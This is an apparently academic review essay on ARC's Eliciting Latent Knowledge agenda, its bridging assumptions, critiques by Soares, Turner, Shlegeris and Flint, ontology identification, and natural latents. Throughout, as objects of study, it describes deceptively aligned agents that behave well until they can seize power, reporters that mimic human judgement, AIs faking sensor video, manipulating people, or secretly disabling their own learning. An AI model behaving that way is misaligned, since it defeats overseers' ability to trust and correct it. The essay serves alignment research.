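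This reply assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy does not much hinder an AI competing for influence. Christiano and colleagues state this assumption openly, but it is a large one, since an unaligned rival would not have to feed or protect anybody. They also assume that people will accept a future in which AIs meet basic needs and otherwise mostly wait, and that both the AI and the people in the chain can reason at least as well as the argument requires.

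Small mistakes could also accumulate along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that people delegate once a day and each handover has a one in ten thousand chance of an error that nobody ever corrects. The chance of at least one such error in ten years would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because their choices each day affect who they will be the next. With the AI's help, people could still change as slowly and cautiously as they do now.

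The comparison is fair but limited, because ordinary life doesn't involve searching every future a powerful AI can imagine for the most appealing successor. Such a search is more likely than a random choice to select somebody who looks trustworthy but isn't. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest delegating to a range of people when the favourite is unusually likely to choose badly.

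### Manipulation that nobody notices

The chain could also fail if somebody influenced the delegates in ways their predecessors could not see. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants to fill the world with paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a woman decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. Every day in between, she has enough to eat and nobody hurts her. Narrow elicitation would not flag the advertisement, because she cannot distinguish its influence from chance, as with the machine that nudged Bob's choice of number. An AI that judged outcomes by her final opinions would conclude that the advertisement had done good.

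A more ambitious form of ELK might reveal such influences, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they explored could achieve it. Their alternative assumes that successful manipulation is rare unless somebody aims for it. Before the woman sees any advertisement, she has no strong preference about which one she sees. In almost all the futures that look equally good to her, she concludes that a world full of paperclips would be bad. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, and she comes to love paperclips in one of 1,000 such futures, paperclips score 0.001 on average. They would score 1 if the AI consulted only the future in which the marketer succeeds. Averaging protects her even if she never learns how the manipulation works or that anyone attempted it.

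To do this, the AI has to consider what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. Reasoning about another agent's unchosen options is much harder than comparing the results of its own possible actions. Christiano and colleagues think it "fairly plausible" that this would remain an open problem after a solution to narrow ELK, so they concede that their route to a safe objective may need a second theoretical advance. An AI less sophisticated than the marketer might also fail to identify which advertisements the marketer was choosing between. Christiano and colleagues hope that it could still reason in general terms about what somebody with the marketer's aims would do.

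The AI might manipulate people in the future into being content with very little, because that could be easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have each future judged by people who don't live in it, so that the AI gains nothing by lowering the inhabitants' standards. The judges might then have different values from everyone in that future. This is a serious complication, but Christiano and colleagues think the basic idea can probably work.

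Averaging people's verdicts across possible situations does harm when most of those situations impair judgement. Suppose that breathing most mixtures of gases slowly damages people's reasoning, too gradually for an observer to notice. If 999 of 1,000 possible atmospheres had this effect, the average verdict would come from people with damaged reasoning, and the verdict of people who could still reason well would look like the product of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues would have the AI depart from the average when one situation most resembles the conditions in which people have always lived. The AI would then have to know which changes to those conditions matter for human thought, which is harder than knowing whether a diamond is in a vault. They regard this as a general problem of rapid technological change, not a problem of alignment, but the training objective would still not be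 safe unless somebody dealt with it.

### From scores to a trained AI

The final step is to train a reward model on the scores, then use it to train a new AI. The reward model would have to be accurate even about futures very different from the ones people scored. A powerful AI would search for whatever future received the highest reward, even if that reward was a mistake, so an error that hardly mattered on the original examples could again lead to something like Cakey's coup.

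A perfect reward model would complete the argument about outer alignment but, as Christiano and colleagues say plainly, would leave inner alignment unsolved.

The table lists the assumptions the argument depends on in addition to a solution to ELK. "Argued for" means that ARC gave reasons for the assumption, "assumed" means that the plan relies on it without much support, and "contested" means that Shimi or ARC raised a serious doubt that remains unresolved.

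| Bridging assumption | Status | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistants can follow instructions that match an unaligned AI's skill, at a similar cost | Assumed | Some skills may not be expressible as instructions |
| The solution to ELK works on every learned part of the system, including the planner | Contested | A separate planner may know things that the predictor does not |
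| People will ask the questions that expose a bad plan | Contested | Lazy predictors may lose track of the relevant facts |
| Narrow facts are enough to judge the near future | Argued for | If it is unclear whether people are safe, something has already gone wrong |
| Keeping people safe costs an AI little in the competition for influence | Assumed | An unaligned rival would not bear this cost |
| People will accept AIs that mostly wait for their decisions | Assumed | Some may want AIs to act on their present values |
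| The AI can predict the delegates' wishes well enough | Argued for | It mainly needs to keep people safe and preserve their options |
| The chain of delegates leads somewhere good | Argued for | People already run a similar risk, though without a powerful search for successors |
| Averaging over possible futures defeats hidden manipulation | Contested | The AI must reason about choices that other agents did not make |
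| The AI can recognise conditions that would damage human judgement | Assumed | The damage may be too gradual for people to notice |
| The reward model stays accurate on unfamiliar futures | Assumed | A powerful AI would seek out its errors |

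## What would remain unsolved after ELK, and whether safety needs it

Christiano and colleagues concede that even if every step of their plan went perfectly, the AI it produced might still try to seize power, because inner alignment would remain unsolved.

### A good reward can produce a bad agent

CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers gave an agent 10 points for getting a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and kept doing so after the researchers moved the coin. The reward was still correct in the new levels, because running past the coin earned nothing, but training was over, so the reward no longer affected the agent's behaviour.

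The same gap affects the shorter route of extracting a predictor's model of human values. That model might keep making good judgements in unfamiliar situations, since the predictor does, but an agent that learned from those judgements might not.

If developers kept training the agent after deployment, the reward would correct its mistakes in CoinRun, where a mistake loses the agent 10 points. This would not work if the agent's first mistake were to seize power, because that could end the training. An agent that plans to behave well until it can take over would also earn high rewards until then, because the reward depends only on whether its behaviour was good.

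Alignment researchers call such an agent deceptively aligned. Christiano and colleagues think the techniques that solve ELK would probably apply to it directly. In both problems, two models do equally well in training but only one is honest, so developers need a regulariser, an extra pressure in training that favours the honest one. But a regulariser may work by exploiting a peculiarity of one dishonest model. For example, ARC considered penalising reporters that work with too many predictors. The human simulator looks only at the video and the actions, so it would give plausible answers with almost any predictor attached, while a direct translator works only with the predictor it translates. A deceptive agent doesn't share the human simulator's peculiarity, so the penalty might do nothing against it. ARC also found a counterexample to the penalty within ELK itself, a reporter that memorises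 what its predictor should look like and outputs nonsense when attached to any other.

ARC's other suggestion is to use imitative generalisation to give people the knowledge a deceptive agent would have, without training an agent that could have a hidden goal. But the plan still ends by training an agent, and that step carries the same risk.

A solution to ELK could help there in a different way. The problem is almost the same for agents as for predictors, so developers could attach a reporter to the new AI and ask what its next action would do to the diamond. This would catch a theft that the agent foresaw, if somebody asked before the agent acted and could still stop it. The reporter would then be a safeguard rather than a source of rewards, and its value would depend on the other safeguards around it.

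### What ARC leaves aside

Inner alignment is not the only omission. Christiano and colleagues list seven things that alignment theorists work on and that they are not doing:

- dealing with the complexity or incoherence of human values;
- worrying about the incentives of powerful optimisers;
- clarifying "agency" or "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it;
- looking for milder forms of optimisation, or studying how a measure stops being reliable once an AI optimises it;
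- designing a philosophically competent reasoner;
- specifying counterfactuals or an adequate decision theory, a rule for choosing between actions;
- defining "honesty", or what it means to understand what a model is doing.

ARC expects some of the problems it omitted to come up again during work on ELK. It argues for leaving them until then because it's hard to solve a problem, or even to say what a solution should look like, before meeting a situation that needs one. That is a reason to postpone these problems, but it doesn't show that safety can be achieved without solving them. At least one, how to handle counterfactuals, comes up again quickly, because ARC's defence against hidden manipulation requires an AI to reason about what a marketer would have done under other circumstances.

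### If the AI outgrows its reporter

ARC's plan is mostly about choosing a safe target for an AI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares argues that getting a very capable AI to pursue any chosen target is harder than choosing the target. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities begin to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He usually compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, though people later invented birth control.

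Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), applies this to ELK through an imaginary conversation, and warns that he may be misrepresenting the other side. In the proposal he considers, a reporter reveals when an AI starts to consider deception. A third system then uses the reports to provoke the bad behaviour during training, where gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters) can remove it.

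He thinks this could fail because an AI's most important gains might not come from gradient descent. Most of what people know about technology accumulated in culture rather than genes. If an AI similarly learned by thinking, reading or experimenting, developers could not easily correct what it had learned by adjusting its training.

He also thinks the AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. He imagines somebody scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. This person learns to decode the visual cortex and keeps up well through the early primates. Then the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that decoded what they saw are no use for following their reasoning about topology. A reporter that kept up would itself have to be very capable, and somebody would then have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

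ELK's defenders reply that the second objection misdescribes the reporter as a separate AI that tries to decode a finished mind from outside. Developers would update the reporter at every step of training, so the problem is to find a good reporter after one small change to the model, given a good one before it. If Soares means only that this might be impossible, he is saying that ELK might be unsolvable, which ARC accepts.

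The objection about gains outside training is harder to answer. ARC considers capabilities that reach far beyond the training data, such as a causal model that holds everywhere, long chains of valid deduction, or continued trial and error after deployment. It asks whether a proposed method would extend along with them, and adds any failure to its list of problems. But ARC's formal statement of ELK covers systems trained by gradient descent and knowledge that helps them do well on the training data. A method could therefore satisfy that statement and still miss whatever an AI worked out after training. It is a further bridging assumption that the reporter will also cover such knowledge.

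This exchange reflects a broader disagreement about precise problem statements. ELK's defenders complain that the sharp left turn is too vague to work on. They want Soares to describe a particular computation an AI might perform and explain why a reporter would lose track of it. They compare him to someone who tells a cryptographer to stop fixing a known kind of eavesdropping because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Critics answer that finding a faithful concrete statement may itself be the hard part of alignment, in which case people who work only on problems they can already state may never reach it.

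The complaint about vagueness is a good reason to continue with ELK, since a vague danger is a poor guide to what to do next, but it doesn't show that ELK covers the danger. Soares supports his prediction of a sudden failure mainly with analogies to evolution, and many researchers who worry about AI think a sharp left turn is unlikely. He also calls a solution to the sharp left turn "necessary but not sufficient".

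### Whether a safe reward is the right goal

Soares thinks ARC's plan leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, objects to the plan's goal because he thinks developers should not try to build a reward that is safe for an AI to maximise.

Such a reward requires what Turner calls robust grading, a way of scoring plans that is correct for every plan the AI can think of. ELK is an attempt to make this possible. Suppose it nearly succeeds, and the vault's AI fully adopts the goal of getting high scores from an owner who consults the reporter. The AI then cares about scores, not the diamond. If some plan would score higher by exploiting an error in the reporter, the AI has a reason to look for it. Turner is 95% confident that any real grading method will have such errors, because there are so many possible plans and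 the AI is much smarter than whoever grades them. He compares this to creating a brilliant sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. He says it would be wiser to create an AI that cares about diamonds.

Turner instead compares reward to a chisel, a tool that shapes a network but doesn't have to resemble the finished result. For example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without wanting it to lift them as often as possible. On this view, rewards matter most early and in the middle of training, while an AI's values are forming. A superintelligent AI that didn't want to change could secretly switch off its own learning, and then the accuracy of its rewards wouldn't matter. If Turner is right, ARC is putting most of its effort into the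 least important rewards, which are those for plans too clever for people to follow.

Turner's main evidence is that people don't simply pursue whatever activates the brain's reward circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to maximise his own reward. He acts out of loyalty, which past rewards helped to form. In the terms of ARC's plan, this is a failure of inner alignment, and Turner says that human values have never arisen in any other way. He counts this as about one bit of evidence, enough to halve the odds that inner alignment to a reward is a good approach. He is right to give it only modest weight, since human brains are a single example and may learn quite differently from artificial networks.

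Two of the people whose ideas Turner criticises have conceded part of his argument. Christiano told him that a reward need not match human preferences exactly, only closely enough, in the situations an AI can reach, that the AI can't predict where the two differ. Hubinger, who helped to introduce the terms "inner" and "outer", has written that their biggest mistake was to presume that developers must find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimises it. But he also accepted a dialogue written by Turner as a fair account of his view. In it, he argues that a trainer who wants an AI to value gold coins might not strictly need a reward that is impossible to cheat, but should in practice worry about the AI learning to fool the trainer along the way.

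Developers could also keep the division into two problems without asking an AI to adopt its reward as a goal. They would first specify a reward that scores outcomes correctly, then look for any training method that yields adequate behaviour, whatever the AI's motives. ELK would still help with the scoring. Turner also admitted that he had not yet described a set of motives he thought would produce good outcomes. His argument is a strong reason to doubt that safety depends on a perfectly graded reward, but a weaker reason to doubt the value of an honest reporter. Developers who try to create an AI that cares about diamonds would still want to know whether they had succeeded.

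### Two routes that avoid a worst-case solution

Christiano and colleagues say they have met nobody who thinks people could safely ignore ELK if it turned out to be a problem in practice. Ignoring it would mean trusting AIs to build a factory in Tanzania without being able to find out whether the factory made tiny drones designed to kill everyone. They think people who are optimistic about alignment expect one of two other things.

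One hope is that ELK will turn out to be easy, even for extremely capable AIs. A reporter trained only on easy questions might keep answering honestly when the questions get harder. Safety would then still need honest reports, but without a worst-case guarantee.

Researchers can test this hope by training a reporter on labels from people who see only part of the evidence, then asking it questions that those people would get wrong but the researchers can check. Honest answers would support the hope, especially if they continued as models became more capable and if examining the network showed that they depended on the predictor's own representation of the diamond. Answers that drifted towards what the labellers would believe would count against it. But the researchers need to know the right answers, and ARC worries about plans that nobody can check. Good results would have to be extrapolated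 to those plans, where an error would matter most.

The other hope is that people can put the problem off. Developers would train only weaker AIs, using techniques that break a task into pieces people can understand. In debate, for instance, AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AIs help people evaluate the work of other AIs. These AIs would then help find a lasting solution, perhaps by doing alignment research.

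For this to work, systems that people can oversee would have to do almost as well as systems trained only on results. Progress by overseeable systems in alignment research, if experts could verify it, would be evidence that this is possible. 
Much better performance from letting an AI learn a subtask in whatever way worked best would be evidence against it, because each such subtask could hide a plan that nobody understood. Developers would also have to hold back from more dangerous systems for long enough, and ARC distrusts relying on that restraint. A method that works for a few years is worth a lot if the AIs it makes possible can solve the rest of the problem in that time, and much less otherwise.

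### Whether to demand a worst-case solution

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris observes that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst case, and that they make mistakes by confusing these reasons. The warning applies to ELK, because Christiano and colleagues give two kinds of reasons for making this assumption.

A method that works for AIs of roughly human ability may fail soon after AIs pass that level, particularly if it relies on AIs being unable to outsmart people. There may be little warning and, if progress is fast, little time to find a replacement.

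Powerful search makes this worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reporter wrongly clears one plan in a million, and that its errors are independent. If the vault's AI considers 100 plans, the chance that the reporter wrongly clears at least one is about 0.01%. If the AI considers ten million, the chance is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰,

or more than 99.99%. The AI may then choose a wrongly cleared plan because faking a perfect video scores better than protecting a real diamond imperfectly. An error rate that would be excellent in an ordinary product could be useless here. But the danger depends on the size of the search. Developers who kept to weaker AIs, or who followed Turner and avoided giving an AI any reason to hunt for the reporter's errors, would not need such a low rate.

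ARC's other reasons are about convenience, since simplified worst cases let its researchers reject ideas quickly on paper. A commenter on Shlegeris's post similarly argues that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one, as it's the simplest assumption available after "this problem never comes up". Convenience is a good reason to look for a worst-case solution, but it has no bearing on whether safety requires one.

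The main drawback of the standard is that it can rule out methods that would have worked with any predictor developers were likely to build. ARC applies it a little more loosely in practice. It doesn't count it against a method if the reporter could answer correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because ordinary training methods would prevent such behaviour. ARC also accepts that a method with a known weakness could keep working for a while. It gives the caricatured example of a method that fails once a tidy predictor has a billion parameters but keeps working for a messy, realistic AI until it has a trillion. Whether that would be enough depends on what people managed to do before AIs reached the limit.

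*What is it to solve the alignment problem* questions the need for such a high standard. It argues against focusing on AIs that people would happily give almost unlimited power, or whose values they would happily see optimised almost without limit. One alternative goal it considers is avoiding a takeover by misaligned AIs. A method with known limits could achieve that if people kept their AIs within those limits.

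Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%. If safety required one, the chance of safety could be no higher than that. ARC expects even a failed search to leave developers with other methods to try if their current one starts to fail.

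## Ontology identification: what a solution would and would not provide

ARC's search for a worst-case solution to ELK concentrated on ontology identification, the task of matching the predictor's variables with human concepts. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If it is 5%, solving it completely would leave ELK almost as hard as before. The other main difficulty they named was learned optimisation, in which a model develops learning or goal-directed reasoning of its own.

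Ontology identification is at least ten years older than ELK, and researchers have restated the problem in ways that change how useful a solution would be.

### An agent that changes its model of the world

De Blanc (2011) posed the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A programmer writes a utility function that gives a score to each state in an agent's model of the world. The agent then adopts a better model with different states, so the function can no longer guide it. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. A quantum model may contain no distinct atoms, so the agent has to work out what its goal now means.

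The programmer could avoid this by scoring the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the room itself and because the agent might manipulate the readings. The SmartVault's owner has the same problem with the camera.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate between the models, which he assumes have a finite number of hidden states. In each model, an action moves the world from one state to another with some probability, and each state produces sensor readings with some probability. Let T₀ˣ be the table of transition probabilities for action x in the old model, and A₀ the table of probabilities for sensor readings. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the same tables for the new model. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that goes the other way.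 A new state s then gets the average score of the old states r that it might correspond to:

U′(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U(r).

Good maps let each model simulate the other:

ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ,

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

Read from right to left, the first condition means that translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of action x there, and translating the result back should give the new model's prediction. A program adjusts φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

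De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four squares at first and is later corrected to five. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

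This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached an end. If its goal had been to stand on the old second square, the new second square would score 1 and the middle square about 0.5, but the method doesn't establish whether the programmer would agree with those scores. De Blanc says the agent can nearly recover its original information after translating there and back, but in his figures the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

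Colthurst (2013) objected that the translated function could jump abruptly between neighbouring states when the new model is much finer than the old one. Someone replied that φ gives probabilities, which can change gradually from one state to the next, so the jumps are avoidable.

A developer with this method could automatically transfer a goal between two small models if both used the same sensors and actions. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. A trained neural network also doesn't come with a list of states and transition probabilities, so the developer would have to extract one before using the method. Someone must also have already written a satisfactory goal in the old model.

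### A machine that makes diamonds

De Blanc wrote his paper at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers developed another version of the problem on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

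Diamond is a convenient goal because it seems exactly definable as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. This version of the problem therefore leaves out the complexity of human values. It also assumes that the program has unlimited computing power and no rivals like itself. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* notes that a machine that had to deal with other agents would also need a suitable decision theory.

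Two obstacles remain. The programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the machine's model represents diamonds. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might predict its sensor readings, illustrates the second obstacle. The programmers know what a program's output means, because it has to match the webcam, but they have no general rule for finding diamonds in the program's inner workings. If they asked for pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI could take control of its own webcam.

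Suppose, then, that they restrict the agent to models made of classical atoms, where they can count the carbon. The agent later sees the results of quantum experiments. De Blanc's agent would switch to a quantum model, but this one has none. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation and ignore the ones that people can see.

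A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital had no candidate formula for making this identification. Even with a formula, somebody would have to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, a question that more facts about brains don't settle. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its old model defined them as arrangements of carbon atoms, it would first have to identify them in its new model.

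A commenter on Arbital argued that the problem comes from how the example is set up, because nobody expects to build a safe AI by writing down a model of the world and pointing to the valuable part. In the commenter's view, an AI that learned from its observations what a programmer is could presumably use the same observations to work out what a programmer is under new physics. The commenter agreed that making an agent care about the outside world is hard, but thought this was a strange way to approach that difficulty.

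The objection is strong against the new-physics scenario but weaker against Arbital's further point that an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. That could happen during ordinary learning, and a goal defined in terms of the old representation would still lose its meaning. According to Arbital, however, developers may be able to avoid the problem in practice if they can follow the changes in an AI's representation.

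A solution to the diamond problem would show developers how to give an agent a goal about the world, rather than about its sensors, when the agent learns its own model of the world. They could not run the resulting program, because it would need unlimited computing power. They would still have to state a more worthwhile goal than making diamonds.

### A predictor and a human with different variables

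In ARC's version, the developer asks the predictor factual questions and people decide what to do with the answers, so there is no goal to translate. The questions about carbon-14 and the chimpanzee don't arise, because narrow elicitation excludes questions of that kind. ARC also limits computation, so its version can't assume unlimited computing power as the diamond version does.

In the test case, the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node represents a fact about the world and arrows show which facts depend on which. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the planned actions as given, calculates the probabilities of everything else, and uses them to predict the rest of the video. The human, who labels the data, does the same with different nodes. The theft must be represented somewhere in the predictor's net, but the net may not have a node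 that corresponds to "the diamond".

Christiano and colleagues make this precise using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. To answer whether this object is at a certain place, the direct translator finds the matching pattern of cells and adds up the probability of every history that contains the pattern there. The human simulator instead works out what people would see and what they would conclude from it.

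Training the reporter to be as simple as possible can fail, because translating is not always simpler than imitating a person. In the example, the translator has to store the whole pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to predict how objects behave grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler than the translator, and training for simplicity selects the wrong reporter. Penalising long computations can fail for a similar reason.

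People might be able to recognise the right translation if they saw it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people live in a simulation and aliens give them its code. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code through science, but perhaps only a few years to find themselves in it, because everything would fit together once they had the right match. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope, because they want a description of how people would check a match for any model, and they did not have one.

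Arbital's story involves an AI that reasons in terms of unfamiliar physics. Christiano and colleagues at ARC think such an AI is unlikely, and that its concepts might be fairly easy to translate. They worry more about messy mismatches, where a model makes good predictions in ways that have no short description in human terms. A method for finding carbon in a quantum model might not help with these.

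With a solution to ARC's version, a developer could ask a predictor about facts that no camera shows and trust the answers, as long as the predictor reasoned in roughly this way. Real predictors may also contain learned optimisers, and Christiano and colleagues have only a rough plan for those. They distrust research that assumes away one of the two difficulties to work on the other, because the boundary between them is vague and separate work on each could miss something important. Their concern is a reason to doubt that ELK can be solved one piece at a time.

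### Whether a general solver would know too much

Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Rob Miles suspect that part of what ARC wants is impossible. In *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), they suppose that a general solver exists and try to show that it would be implausibly powerful.

They begin with a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault at the end?" and a set C of cases in which it has a true answer. People can answer perfectly in a smaller easy set E, such as plans that use only one actuator, and can tell which cases belong to E. The solver receives labelled examples from E and a predictor. It may assume that the predictor does useful computation, meaning that some simple function of its internal activity would answer the question well enough to meet two requirements:

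- **Safety:** the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- **Generalisation:** the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside E.

Each requirement is trivial without the other. A reporter that always answers "no" is safe, and one that always answers "yes" generalises. Together they allow the following procedure:

1. Run the solver on E. The reporter answers "yes" to a new case, perhaps a plan that uses two actuators, and the safety requirement means that it's right.
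2. Add the new case to the labelled examples, which makes the easy set larger.
3. Find another predictor that does useful computation relative to the larger set, perhaps by training it on different sensors, and run the solver again.
4. Keep every reporter, and answer "yes" whenever any of them does. None of them ever gives a false "yes", so the whole collection never does either.

If a suitable predictor always exists, the procedure can continue until the easy set includes all of C. The collection would then answer every case correctly, even though people labelled only plans with one actuator.

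Flint and his co-authors find this hard to believe because people sometimes have to change their concepts, and how they change them depends on what they want. At a paragliding event, the organisers divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and chose one that suited their purposes. A solver that extended people's concepts to every strange case would have to know people's purposes, but it was trained only on answers to factual questions. A solver that stopped before the strange cases would have to recognise them, which also seems to require knowing what people care about.

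One author gave a sharper example in the discussion of the post. A surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image. The dog seems healthy but starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating a dog does no harm, nor does turning a diamond into its mirror image. The reporter apparently needs information about what people value in dogs to avoid extending "healthy" to the mirror-image dog.

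Readers objected to nearly every step. One reader showed that a procedure can keep improving forever without ever covering every case. For example, a procedure for judging whether an article is about astrology might improve each round only by covering articles with one more blank space at the end. The authors agreed that they would need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each round.

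Another reader pointed out that errors accumulate. Suppose a vault has 20 on/off actuators, half of its roughly one million states are safe, and each new label has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. If the procedure adds one state at a time, the chance of labelling every safe state correctly is less than one in 10²⁰⁰. One proposed remedy was to require agreement among several reporters, each trained on a different kind of sensor. This would help only if the reporters made independent mistakes, which the same reader doubted because all the sensors obey the same physics.

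Several people said that repeating the procedure can't create information that was missing from the original labels. The authors replied that the steps might be a slow way of working out what the labels already implied. The dispute is then about how much easy cases imply about hard ones, which neither side could establish.

The strongest reply is that the argument limits the set C to cases with a clear answer, but its puzzle about values comes from cases where the concepts themselves are in doubt. ELK doesn't require answers to those cases. A reporter could label a case unclear, and the owner could choose a plan that kept the diamond safe in an ordinary way. The mirror-image dog still shows that unclear cases can be difficult to recognise. ARC's use of explanations might help, since that dog looks healthy for an unusual reason, but a dog that has just had a valuable new operation also looks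 healthy for an unusual reason. Rejecting everything unusual would therefore be safe but would make the AI much less useful.

Flint, Shimi and Miles acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility. With a proof, developers would know not to expect a guaranteed reporter from a finite set of easy examples alone. They could still train a reporter without a guarantee, or study a network piece by piece until they understood it. Even without a proof, the argument gives developers a reason to ask how any proposed solver would determine when to stop.

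### Variables that any good model must contain

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask which concepts are certain to have a counterpart in somebody else's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which is inferred rather than observed. Alice wants to be sure that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

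Her variable Λ has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that Λ explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits, and ε is zero in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example because it can be measured in any one region and, given the temperature, the detailed motion in one region gives almost no further information about the motion in a distant one.

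Under the theorem, if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's is a function of Bob's. Bob's variable explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must contain anything they share. Alice's variable can be read from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is shared and must be contained in Bob's.

Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. So Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone. Therefore, among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents guarantee a translation.

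Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the main step with a biased coin. Carol knows nothing about the bias, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once she knows the bias. The majority result approximately satisfies redundancy, because both batches usually have the same majority.

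They may differ if the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority in the other batch is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06, and the doubt is then worth up to one bit. The exact calculation gives an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem adds the error in mediation to twice the error in redundancy:

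0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Someone who knows only the bias therefore has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing. If Alice thinks in terms of "mostly heads" and Bob in terms of the exact bias, her concept is almost entirely contained in his, but not the reverse, since "mostly heads" could mean 51% or 99%.

In ELK, Alice would be the vault's owner and Bob the predictor. If "the diamond is in the vault" were a natural latent for the owner, the predictor's variables would have to contain it, however alien the rest of its model was. A developer could then know, before training any reporter, that there was something to elicit. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that agents who want to communicate should attach words to natural latents, though the agents would still have to find out which word refers to which latent.

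The guarantee is weakest when a plan can fool the cameras, which is when the owner most needs it. Let X₁ and X₂ be the views from two cameras. Ordinarily, either view shows whether the diamond is there. If a plan can fool both cameras, neither view does, so the diamond's presence no longer satisfies redundancy. Both views still show whether a diamond appears on screen, but the owner already knew that. The owner could choose other parts of the world for X₁ and X₂, but the owner's probabilities for what happens there would then have to match the predictor's. They are unlikely to match for plans that people can't follow.

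Natural latents don't always exist, either. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be determined with certainty from either one alone, and most useful examples are approximate. *Natural Latents* does not test these conditions on a trained network. It cites evidence that networks contain recognisable human concepts, that developers can merge separately trained models, and that different networks tend to develop similar internal representations. This evidence makes shared concepts more plausible, but it doesn't measure mediation or redundancy, and we can infer little from it about models that reason far better than people do.

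The theorem also does not provide a way to compute the translation. The prime factors of a large number are a function of that number, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. The diamond's location might similarly be determined by the predictor's variables but take too long to compute. The developer would then know that the variables determine the location but still have no reporter that met ARC's limit on running time.

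## A sufficiency argument written out in full: the debate safety case

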